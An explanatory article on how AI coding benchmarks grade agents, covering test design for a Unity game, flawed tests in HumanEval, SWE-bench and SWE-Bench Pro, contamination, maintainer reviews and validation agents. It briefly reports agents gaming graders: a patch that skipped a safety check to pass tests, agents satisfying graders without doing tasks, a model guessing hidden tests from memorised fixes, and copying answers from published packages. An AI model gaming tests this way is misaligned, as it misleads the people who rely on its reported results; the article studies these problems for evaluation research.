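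This affects object-oriented programming, the style that Unity scripts use, in which a new class (a template for objects) can inherit functions from an existing one. Even though their code is the same, inherited functions need testing again in each new class, unless nothing in that class interacts with them. For example, suppose a white box stores its state as a number, with 0 meaning "not owned". A new "bonus box" class inherits the collision function and adds a function that sets the number to 0 when the bonus runs out. The player can now own the same box twice, and win with only seven boxes, because the added function changes data that the inherited one relies on.

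Both axioms are claims about what should count as enough testing. They state only that programs with these problems exist, not how often parts that pass their own tests fail together.

### Twenty parts, each right 95% of the time

If a game has twenty parts, and each independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all twenty are right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. For a 90% chance that they are all right, each part would need to be right about 99.5% of the time. If there are also twenty connections between the parts, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that every part and connection is right falls to about 13%.

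The parts are unlikely to be independent, mostly because one model usually writes all of them. A model that is good at Unity will tend to get most parts right, while one that misinterprets the task will get several wrong at once. Suppose each part is right 99% of the time in half of all projects and 91% of the time in the other half. The average is still 95%, but the chance that all twenty parts are right is 82% in the first group and 15% in the second, which averages to 48%. Such variation between projects always raises the chance that all twenty are right above what independence would give, for the same reason that good and bad days raise pass^k. That chance can be at most 95%, and only if all twenty parts are always right or wrong together.

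Dependence between faults could in theory lower the share of fault-free games instead. If every game had exactly one faulty part, and each part was the faulty one equally often, each part would still be right 95% of the time but no game would be free of faults. There is no obvious reason why faults would be spread so evenly.

The 36% is therefore probably too low an estimate of how often all the parts are right, but some games with twenty correct parts will still fail because the parts don't work together. Agents can also run and repair their work, and some faults do little harm. Measured scores tend to fall as projects grow or involve more services, but this calculation can't predict by how much.

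### Integration and end-to-end tests

Automated tests can still find connection faults. Integration tests run several parts together, and end-to-end tests run the whole product much as a user would. A fixed test suite can include both. Luo and colleagues argue that many failures, such as unresponsive controls and unreachable objectives, can't be seen until someone plays the game, but they count scripted input as playing.

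For the eight-box game, an end-to-end test could load the entry scene, simulate the key presses that steer the player to each white box, and check for the win message. Which faults it finds depends on how it controls and observes the game:

| Fault | Unit tests | Moves the player by code, reads positions from the engine | Presses keys, reads positions from the engine | Presses keys, uses only the screen image |
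|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player has no tag | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eighth box has no script | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Layers do not collide | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D key missing from settings | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Eighth box outside camera's view | No | No | No | Yes |
| Count not reset on restart | No | If it restarts | If it restarts | If it restarts |

A test that moves the player by code bypasses the input settings, so it doesn't reveal that the D key is missing from them. A test that reads the boxes' positions from the engine can steer to the eighth box even though a player would never see it. A test that uses only the keyboard and the screen image avoids both problems but is much harder to write, because it has to recognise boxes in a picture and work out where to go. No test finds the restart fault unless its author thought of restarting the game.

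Unit tests are still useful because a failed one points to a particular function, while a failed end-to-end test may show only that the game can't be won. A single successful playthrough also leaves much of the code untested, as the antidecomposition axiom would suggest.

APPS already tests most of its programs end to end, through the same text input and output that a person would use. HumanEval's tests call a function, as other code would. Both benchmarks therefore test code through the interface its users would use. Users of the eight-box game would use a keyboard and a screen.

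## How often do the tests themselves get it wrong?

The tests sometimes pass wrong code (false acceptance) or fail correct code (false rejection). This happens even with short functions and repairs to well-maintained Python projects, which should suit fixed tests better than games do because programmers wrote the tests for exactly this kind of code. Researchers have measured both kinds of error, mostly by writing better tests or by having programmers read the existing ones.

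### Wrong code that passes

HumanEval's task 58 is to return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT wrote a function that sorted the common elements and then converted them to a set, a Python data type that doesn't keep its items in order. The function passed every HumanEval test because the tests used only a few short lists, and the results happened to come out sorted. It failed on a pair of lists that both contained 6, 8 and 1.

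In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) found this fault using a method called EvalPlus. For each task, ChatGPT wrote about 30 awkward inputs, and a program then altered these, for example by adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list, to produce up to a thousand more. They ran a reference solution on the same inputs to get the expected outputs. By their count, this raised the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764.

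On the new tests, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. Across 26 models, the largest relative falls were 19.3% for pass@1 and 28.9% for pass@100. Two open models that scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests overtook it on the new ones. Just 16 tests per task, chosen partly because they had caught other models' mistakes, lowered GPT-4's score almost as far, to 78.0%. So the choice of inputs mattered much more than the number of tests.

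Liu and colleagues also found faults in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. One of these, a function that checks dates, rejects 31 December 1999 because a pair of brackets is missing. None of the original tests used such a date, so the fault did not affect their results. A test that used one and took its expected value from the reference solution would have failed every correct program.

A repository has far more behaviour to check than a function. In one SWE-bench task, users of the algebra library SymPy reported that creating the point (1, 2) with automatic evaluation turned off caused a crash, with an error that imaginary coordinates are not allowed. An agent called CodeStory stopped the crash by skipping the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation is off. Its patch passed the tests, although SymPy would now accept points with imaginary coordinates in that mode. The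 human fix repaired the check instead.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined the 877 patches with which three agents had passed tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They first ran the developers' test files that SWE-bench leaves out, which are the ones the original pull request didn't edit. On average, 7.8% of the passing patches failed these tests, which lowered the agents' scores by 3.8 to 5.2 points.

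Wang and colleagues then built a tool, PatchDiff, in which a language model looks for a test that the human fix passes and the agent's patch fails, or the reverse. It found one for 29.6% of the patches. A difference in behaviour isn't necessarily an error, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 to be certainly wrong and four to be correct, and couldn't settle the other 51. If the sample is typical, about 11% of all passing patches are certainly wrong, and the agents' scores were about six points too high. The share of wrong patches could be much larger, depending on how many of the 51 are wrong.

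In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests and checked the suspicious results themselves. They found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 Verified tasks. On those 26 tasks, 92 of the 584 passing patches (15.7%) were wrong, a rate that doesn't apply to the rest of the benchmark. They also found that the part of the grader that reads test results from a log sometimes mistook a line of description for the name of a test, and so lost track of the real one. Fixing this exposed another 79 patches on Verified that should have failed.

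*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study. GPT-5 wrote tests for code that the human fix affected but the original tests never ran. It then created mutants, which are copies of the correctly repaired program with a deliberate fault, and wrote more tests to catch any that still passed. The researchers ran the strengthened tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, taken from the 30 best agents on SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 2,184 (19.8%) failed. The leading agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth.

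UTBoost's tests had rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. The measured rate of false acceptance therefore depends heavily on how thorough the tests are, and also on how strict they are. Yu and colleagues checked their new tests by hand, found that those for 53 tasks required details specific to the human fix, and corrected them. Excluding these tasks leaves 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%.

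Some of the remaining failures are debatable. One Django task is to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can hold only text. Twenty-five patches didn't convert the password to text, so they crashed when a new test used a number. But the request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords. *TestJack* (2026) found similar uncertainty in 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a newer benchmark. Each task description left out something that the reference solution did and most of the passing models didn't, so it was unclear whether those models had made a mistake.

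Harder tasks don't seem to have better tests. On 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of larger changes in several programming languages, the SWE-ABS method lowered scores by 16.5 points on average, compared with 14.6 on Verified. Agents also sometimes satisfy a grader without doing the task. One model appeared to have solved 351 SWE-Bench Pro tasks this way, but only 237 remained solved when *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) prevented it.

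### Right code that fails

Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, includes a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user filed an issue saying that the diagrams ignored type hints, the notes in Python code that give a variable's type. The programmer who fixed this put part of the solution in a new function called `get_annotation`, which the new test file imports by name. The name doesn't appear in the issue. An agent that makes the diagrams show type hints but names its function something else will still fail, because the import error stops the tests from running.

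This case comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). OpenAI ran its o3 model on the Verified tasks 64 times and picked out the 138 that it didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, as with pylint, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution.

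In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. For example, SymPy's `nthroot_mod` function solves equations in modular arithmetic. One pull request fixed three issues with it, and the pull request's tests cover all three. The SWE-bench task describes only one of them, that the function misses a root when the answer is zero. Models often fixed this issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

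The 59.4% can't be extended to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed. A model can fail a task when the test rejects correct work, so flawed tests may be more common in that group. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, 16.4% of the benchmark's tasks would be flawed.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, estimated how many of the benchmark's 500 tasks have tests that would reject some reasonable, correct fix. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, judged each task from its description and tests, and agreed that 117 of them, or 23%, have this problem. In one, a Django date field crashes when somebody enters an enormous year. The test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0", but the issue doesn't specify what it should return.

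Aggarwal and Hu checked the method on tasks that people had already examined. It flagged 89% of the tasks whose tests were known to be too strict and 4% of those whose tests were known to be fine. Correcting for these error rates would barely change the 23%, but both sets consisted of clear cases, and the method may do worse on borderline ones.

Aggarwal and Hu also had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tests, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the requested change. Of these, 61% now passed, which would give each of the top 30 agents 33 to 60 more solved tasks and change the rank of 28 of them. These gains are upper limits, since loosening any test lets more patches pass. When they made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, and most of those they inspected had missed a related case that the original test correctly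 checked.

Verified's tests accepted some wrong fixes, which raised scores, and rejected some correct ones, which lowered them. The stronger tests in SWE-ABS lowered scores by 14.6 points on average, and looser tests could raise them by as many as 12. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel for a particular agent, because the first depends on how often it writes careless fixes and the second on how often its choices happen to match the original programmer's.

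### SWE-Bench Pro

In the same February announcement, OpenAI recommended that companies report scores on SWE-Bench Pro instead. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected. It describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, carried out with help from Claude. The most common fault was that the tests barely checked the requested feature. In one task, users should be able to register for a discussion site without giving an email address, but both tests supply one. In another task, an operator called "is not one of" should return true for the value 3 and the list 5, 3.14159, 4. The original programmers got this wrong and their test expects false, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

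OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro and published the results in July as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Those 286 then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and studied the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In the other, five engineers examined each task, and they judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

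OpenAI estimated from these results that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation after five months. The estimate covers both kinds of error. Some tests were too strict or enforced requirements missing from the instructions, some instructions were misleading, and other tests were weak enough for incomplete work to pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, more than twice as often as the agents did. Nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks as closely, so the audit could have missed faults there. Ganhotra also points out that OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks, which makes the figure hard for outsiders to check.

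The benchmark's makers published what amounts to a reply in October. Dan and colleagues, at Scale AI and Reflection AI, reviewed all 731 tasks, discarded 89 and repaired 391. Together these make up 66% of the benchmark, but that doesn't mean two thirds of the verdicts had been wrong. The largest group of repairs, 228, dealt mostly with the grading set-up, for instance by running only the relevant tests instead of a whole repository's. Another 119 added a requirement that the tests had enforced but the instructions hadn't mentioned.

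When an audit led to corrected instructions, a second engineer checked them by solving the task from the new text alone. One corrected task is to list the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name is unreadable, the test expects "Sample", but several agents reasonably returned the folder name, "Sample.app". After the instructions were corrected to require dropping ".app", every system with reported results solved the task. Of 27 tasks with corrected instructions, no tested system had previously solved 18. All the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18, which is good evidence that the instructions had been at fault.

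The repaired benchmark has 642 tasks. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of them and Claude Fable 5.1 solves 99.1%, a difference of two tasks. Dan and colleagues conclude that small gaps between the strongest systems no longer reflect ability, but think the benchmark is still useful for comparing weaker or cheaper systems.

### Contamination

Contamination means that a benchmark's tasks or solutions were in a model's training data. SWE-bench is particularly vulnerable to it because its tasks come from public repositories that many companies train on.

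OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. The tests for one Django task require a new setting called `edit_only`, which isn't explicitly requested in the description. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had perhaps added a setting with that name around version 4.1, and that it would include the setting because hidden tests would check for new behaviour.

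OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every Verified task, trying different approaches over 15 turns. One model rated how much each answer revealed about the task, another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away, and staff reviewed the strongest cases. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, reproduced the human fix down to the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment from code that a fix had removed. GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition that another fix had added. These examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many or how much this raised their scores.

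Companies now mention memorisation alongside their own results. Ganhotra quotes notes about it from the launches of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for SWE-Bench Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, for both Verified and Pro. He also cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, which used HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of Python problems. It found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the problems most and least similar to their training data. Part of that gap may exist because common problems are also easier.

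A bad test passes incorrect code or fails correct code. When a benchmark is contaminated, a test can correctly pass a fix that the model remembers, but the result no longer shows that the model could repair a program it hadn't seen. Better tests don't solve this problem, and new tasks written to avoid it can still have bad tests. The two defects also make each other worse. When a test requires a name that the description leaves out, a model that remembers the original fix has a large advantage over one that solves the problem independently.

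### Comparing two models when 30% of the tasks are broken

Suppose 219 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 original tasks (30%) are broken and the other 512 are sound. The overall score is then 0.7 times the pass rate on the sound tasks plus 0.3 times the pass rate on the broken ones.

If no submission could pass a broken task, no model could score above 70%. The best score before OpenAI's audit was 80.3%. Even a model that solved all the sound tasks would need to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach that, whether through weak tests, lucky guesses, memory or fixes that matched the original. Models can therefore gain points on broken tasks for reasons that may have little to do with skill, so these tasks don't simply lower every score by the same amount.

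Here are two imaginary models near the top:

| | Sound tasks passed | Broken tasks passed | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 486 of 512 (94.9%) | 99 of 219 (45.2%) | 80.0% |
| Model B | 497 of 512 (97.1%) | 66 of 219 (30.1%) | 77.0% |

Model B fails less than two thirds as many of the valid tasks as Model A does. Model A still leads by three points overall because it passed 33 more of the broken tasks.

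Luck alone can produce smaller gaps. If two equally good models each had an independent 50% chance of passing any broken task, their overall scores would differ by more than 1.4 points about a third of the time. Real models tend to pass and fail the same tasks, which would shrink this gap, but contamination could widen it if one model had seen more of the fixes. A 15-point difference on the broken tasks, as in the table, moves the overall score by 4.5 points. Without separate results for the sound tasks, readers can't rule out that a 4.5-point lead comes entirely from the broken ones.

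## Do repository-level benchmarks close the gap?

A model that writes a HumanEval function can ignore everything outside that function. In a repository, it also has to find the right code and avoid breaking whatever depends on it. Suppose a function returns a customer's name, and a patch makes it return the name and email address. The function may be fine on its own, but the invoices that use it will now print both. SWE-bench's pass-to-pass tests can catch this, so the benchmark covers a kind of fault between components that HumanEval doesn't.

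But the parts of a repository already work together when the model receives it, and most patches only have to keep those connections intact. A fixed set of tests also still determines the score.

### What SWE-bench Verified contains

Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, analysed the benchmark's 500 tasks for Epoch AI. The programmers who vetted the tasks estimated how long each would take an experienced engineer who knew the code. The table shows these estimates and the average number of lines changed in the human fixes.

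| Estimated time | Share of tasks | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 tasks | Not given |

The time estimates may be too low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had engineers complete four of the tasks marked as under 15 minutes, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the whole table, and it is unclear how well those engineers knew the repositories.

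Bug fixes make up 87% of the tasks. Another 9% are requests for new features, and 4% are refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does. Nearly half of the tasks come from Django, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

The tasks are small because of how they were selected. SWE-bench includes only pull requests that also changed the project's tests, which favours isolated bugs. Reviewers for SWE-bench Verified then removed tasks with unclear descriptions, even though an agent could have solved some of them by finding out more. Clear, isolated tasks are easier to grade fairly, but they leave out most of the work of deciding what to build and how its parts should fit together.

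Brand and Denain concluded that near-perfect scores would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python repositories on their own. Models have since reached about 95%, and contamination is the main reason to doubt that they can do this. Fixing such issues is a much narrower ability than building software.

### Larger changes and whole programs

Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, built SWE-Bench Pro to test larger changes (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories and leaves out trivial edits. The reference solutions average 107 lines across four files. Scale AI published 731 of the tasks and kept 858 secret. The other 276 come from private code bought from start-ups.

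The grader uses fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, as in SWE-bench. Tests of new features often call functions by names an agent couldn't guess, as with pylint's `get_annotation`. Deng and colleagues therefore add a list of requirements, based on the tests, to each task description. Where necessary, they also name the functions and classes the tests expect. This prevents some false rejections, but it also makes some design decisions for the agent.

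In autumn 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score on the public tasks, 43.6%. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of them but only 15.7% of the tasks from start-ups. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of company code. Memorisation could also explain part of it, since models are unlikely to have seen the private repositories. About a year later, the best models solved nearly all the public tasks that remained after the audits and repairs.

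Datacurve, another data company, avoided published solutions altogether. Its benchmark, DeepSWE, has 113 newly written tasks set in 91 real open-source repositories, according to Epoch AI. One task is to extend ABS, a small programming language, so that users can select every second or third item in a list instead of only an unbroken range. The tests, also written by hand, check what the software does, regardless of how the agent organised its code. For the ABS task, they could run short ABS programs and check the output.

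DeepSWE's tasks are also larger. *The DeepSWE Scenario Catalog*, an unofficial guide, gives a median of 612 added lines for the reference solutions and 38 hidden tests per task. GPT-6 Astra scored 74.1% in September 2026, the highest of the seven models in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). New tasks reduce contamination, but TestJack found that some of these are ambiguous.

An agent working on DeepSWE still starts with working software. NL2Repo-Bench supplies an empty folder and a written description of a Python library, and grades the result with the original library's tests. ProgramBench, by researchers at Meta, Stanford and Harvard, supplies a compiled program and its documentation. The agent can run the program and has to write new source code that behaves the same way.

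*Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes ProgramBench's 200 programs, which range from entr, which runs a command whenever a file changes, to ffmpeg, which converts audio and video. An AI agent created the tests by recording how each original program responds to various inputs. The tests use those responses as the correct answers, and the agent being tested can organise its own version in any way. This method requires a finished program to compare against, which doesn't exist when somebody asks for a new game.

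By mid-2026 no model had passed every test for any of the 200 programs. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. Newer models may have improved on this. The number of tests also affects these results, since an agent has many chances to miss an option in a program with hundreds of them.

| Benchmark | What the agent starts with | What it delivers | Where the tests come from |
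|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Working repository, detailed requirements | Change to several files | The original projects, with some removed after review |
| DeepSWE | Working repository, description of a new task | Larger change | Written by hand for the benchmark |
| NL2Repo-Bench | Description, empty folder | Python library | The original library |
| ProgramBench | Compiled program, documentation | Source code of a whole program | An AI agent's record of the original's behaviour |

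### Would maintainers accept the patches?

A patch can pass every test and still be one that a project's maintainers wouldn't merge. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether to merge each patch or ask for changes, without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

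The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the human fixes that their projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. Evidently, maintainers disagree with one another or their standards have changed. METR allows for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model whose patches would be merged 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not be merged. The models' adjusted merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below their SWE-bench scores, or 35 points without the adjustment. The maintainers rejected some patches for failing to fix the issue or for breaking other code, so the benchmark had falsely accepted them. They rejected others for poor code quality, such as wordy code or a style that didn't match the project's, though those patches may have done exactly what the issue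 asked. GPT-5's patches had noticeably more quality problems than those of Anthropic's models.

The study is in some ways unfair to the models. Each model had one attempt, whereas a programmer normally revises a patch after a review, and METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. Some maintainers may also have recognised the human fixes, which would have raised the 68% baseline and made the models look worse. But METR told the maintainers not to penalise patches that lacked new tests, which helped the models.

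METR also found that merge rates were improving about ten points a year more slowly than test scores. This result is weak, because it is not statistically significant when the comparison includes only models that were the best at their release. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025, so today's models may do better.

### FrontierCode

Cognition has built a benchmark to study the same question as METR, though unlike METR it sells a coding agent, Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories. More than 20 maintainers of those projects created the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote down in advance what a patch would need for them to merge it.

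Some of these criteria are "blockers", and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. Failing others, such as readability, only lowers the score. The grader runs ordinary tests, limits which files and how many lines the agent may change, and uses a language model to assess code quality. If a test wouldn't run because the agent chose a different function name, another model edits the test to fit. The grader can also run the agent's own tests on the unfixed code, where they have to fail, because a test that passes there doesn't check the fix.

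One task is to write a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning that a program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines directly to the error output, roughly like this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Other files may stop working.\n";
```

The user sees the same text as if both lines had used `LOG_WARNING`, so tests of the program's current output couldn't find the problem. But if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line will go there. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scores zero. Another maintainer might have let it through, though, since METR's reviewers often rejected code that their own projects had accepted.

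Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks and more blockers, and it puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with an average score of 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. These scores are not the share of patches that maintainers would merge.

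In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Cognition's reviewers often found cases the original programmers had overlooked. These differences probably make the grading more accurate, but they also mean FrontierCode 2.0 may set a higher standard than the projects do.

Cognition has an interest in the results because it also makes a coding model, SWE-2, and advertised the model's 50.0% score on FrontierCode 1.1. In Cognition's comparison of eight models on both versions, SWE-2 dropped from third place to sixth, scoring 23.9% on the new version. It is somewhat reassuring that the company published this. Kimi K3, the model from which Cognition developed SWE-2, fell by about the same amount, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that Cognition had tuned SWE-2 to the older tasks.

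Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer false acceptances than SWE-Bench Pro in one place, and 81% fewer grading errors of all kinds than other leading benchmarks in another. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't check which claim is right.

### Tests fitted to each submission

Fixed tests work best when the instructions specify the names and formats that the tests use. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* page gives the example of a SWE-Bench Pro task about importing book data. Its instructions are 5,888 characters long and mention 32 functions, files and other code names. People rarely write requests like that. The page contrasts this with a 549-character request from Snorkel AI's own benchmark that contains almost no code names. For that request, the agent has to find out why a database's log keeps growing for hours until somebody restarts the service, although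 users still get their data.

Snorkel AI, a data company, built Senior SWE-Bench with researchers from Princeton and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. It has 100 tasks, half of them private, from 12 open-source projects. Tasks based on bug reports, like the one about the database log, can use fixed tests because the correct behaviour is known and the software's interface already exists. Requests for new features are harder to test this way because the agent invents part of the interface.

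Fixed tests can reject good solutions, as lead researcher Henry Ehrenberg illustrates in Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026), the transcript of a talk. His example is a task to let one evaluation consist of several steps in Harbor, a program for running AI evaluations. The original programmer made Harbor look for a folder called `steps`, but `phases` would have worked just as well. A fixed test that creates a `steps` folder would reject a good solution that looks for `phases`.

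Senior SWE-Bench deals with this by having a second AI agent, the validation agent, write tests after seeing the submission. A human expert first writes general instructions for testing the feature, which the agent solving the task never sees. For Harbor, these instructions include checking that the steps run in order and that their scores combine correctly. The validation agent, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the instructions and the submitted patch. If the patch uses `phases`, the agent writes a test that creates a folder with that name. A judge model reviews the test and can ask for changes. The test then runs without a model deciding the result. Fixed tests separately check that Harbor's old single-step evaluations still work.

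The tests may check only behaviour that the request describes, project conventions that affect how the software works, and practices with no reasonable alternative. For example, a patch can fail for returning 20 million database records at once, even if the request didn't ask for a limit.

Claude Opus 5.5 passes all the tests in 61.8% of its attempts. When the grader also requires the code to pass several quality checks, mostly by judge models, this falls to 39.3%. This 22-point drop is close to the one METR found with human reviewers, although the tasks and models differ. Snorkel AI also checked whether the tasks were possible by giving agents versions with extra hints. The agents solved all but about five.

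### What could go wrong with a validation agent?

A test that adapts to a submission can miss mistakes by adapting to them. Suppose the task is to add album sharing to a photo website. The submitted server code accepts requests at `/shares`, but the button on the web page sends them to `/share`. A validation agent that reads the server code and tests `/shares` will find that it works, while every user who clicks the button gets an error. This is the same kind of fault as in the game whose settings use "Jump" while its script checks for "jump". A test that clicked the button would find the fault, so the result depends heavily on which part of the software the expert instructs the agent to test.

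The validation agent also has to distinguish a mistake from a legitimate choice. In the original Harbor feature, a step with a missing score counts as zero. A submission might instead leave that step out of the average, which would give a higher result. Unless the request or the expert's instructions specify how to treat missing scores, the agent has to guess whether this is a mistake.

Correct work can also fail the tests. Ehrenberg warns that a helper program used in the tests might assume one address or data format when another would be equally valid. He also says his team first expected a strong coding agent to write good tests from a single prompt, but the agents made many kinds of mistakes.

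To check the process, Snorkel AI runs the validation agent three times on the reference solution and three times on an empty patch, and rejects the task unless the reference passes every time and the empty patch fails every time. Three runs can easily miss an occasional error. If the agent wrongly failed the reference solution 10% of the time, the task would still have a 73% chance (0.9^3) of passing this part of the check.

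Reference solutions and empty patches are also the easiest submissions to grade. It is harder to grade unusual designs that work, or ordinary ones that almost work. Snorkel AI tries several correct solutions, which helps with the unusual designs. Testing the validation agent on mutants of the reference solution, each with one broken connection, would show how often it accepts a solution that almost works.

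Two submissions with the same fault may also get different verdicts, because the agent writes new tests for each. With only 100 tasks, a few inconsistent verdicts could change the ranking of models with close scores. However, this approach lets the benchmark use the kind of short request that people actually write, and the validation adds only about 11% to a typical task's running time.

Better tests also don't stop an agent from copying the answer. Snorkel AI blocks access to GitHub during evaluation, but Ehrenberg points out that an agent can still install a published package of the same software and look for the finished feature inside it.

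### Scenes, screens and players

Some of these tasks involve multi-component software. Senior SWE-Bench includes Immich, which backs up photos, and PostHog, which analyses how people use websites. Both combine servers, databases and web pages, and a new feature may need changes to several of them. The database log always seems to start growing just after a transaction (a group of database changes made together) that spans several fragments of the log, so a test would need such a transaction to reproduce the fault.

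However, none of the benchmark's 12 projects is a game or a game engine. Seven are applications, such as Immich and PostHog, and the other five are libraries, developer tools and a service. The benchmark's tests run commands, send requests to services and use web page components, so they don't have to load a scene or play a game. ProgramBench's copy of ffmpeg has to produce video, but the original program can supply the correct video for comparison.

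Suppose the eight-box game were a repository and the task were to add a restart button. A test that only called the new script could pass even if the button didn't work. The grader would have to click the button and then play the game again, because a restart that reset the count but left the boxes blue would make the second game impossible to win.

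## Does a project that compiles and runs do what was asked?

A game engine needs no information about the intended game to report code that doesn't compile, references to missing files, and crashes. A build check needs no tests written for a particular game, so researchers can apply it to thousands of projects. But it tests only that a project compiles, loads or starts, so even an empty project passes.

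Besides checking that a project compiles and runs, a grader can measure structural match (how closely the project's parts agree with those of a reference version) and, for a game, record what happens as it runs. Three studies from 2026 tried these approaches on code for game engines, and their results depend heavily on details of the set-up.

### Four measures of a Unity game

For *Mage*, Liu and Tatar tested four small, publicly downloadable models, with 7 to 30 billion parameters, on the 26 Unity mini-games that include the eight-box game. For each game, a model had to write the single C# file that builds the scene. It had three attempts with each of three kinds of input.

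The first input is a plain description of a type of goal, such as gaining ownership of something. The other two are intermediate representations, structured descriptions partway between an idea and finished code, which a program extracted from the original Unity projects. The smaller one contains the original scripts, their settings, the tags, and the chain of events that leads to a win. The larger one adds every object in the scene, including the camera and the walls. Models given a structured input didn't also get the plain description. One model couldn't fit the longest whole-scene inputs, so Liu and Tatar left out that combination, leaving 858 attempts in total.

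They used four measures:

| Measure | What it checks | Attempts covered |
|---|---|---|
| Compile success | Unity reports no errors in the code | All |
| Runtime success | The code also builds its scene without crashing, and Unity exits cleanly | All |
| Structural fidelity | Script names, object names, component types and tags match the original's | Those that ran |
| Mechanism adherence | The events, conditions and effects that lead to winning or losing match the original's | All |

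The first two are build checks. A program scores mechanism adherence by reading the C# code without running it, so code that doesn't compile also gets a score.

The last two measures use F1, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of items in the generated game that match the original, and recall is the share of the original's items that appear in the generated game:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
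```

In the original eight-box game, the path to winning has two steps. The `ChangeColor` script responds when the player touches a box, and the `GoalManager` script keeps checking whether the count has reached its target. If a generated game has both steps and one extra step, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. If it has only two steps and the second script is named `WinCounter`, one step matches and F1 is 0.5.

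The table shows average success rates across models, and the range of the models' F1 scores for the steps that lead to a win.

| Input | Compiled | Ran | F1 for winning steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 54% | 43% | 0.12 for every model |
| Scripts and path to winning | 19% | 14% | 0.82 to 1.00 |
| Whole scene | 29% | 21% | 0.61 to 0.96 |

The last row covers only three models. For those three, the smaller structured input had a runtime success rate of 18%, so the two structured inputs did about equally well.

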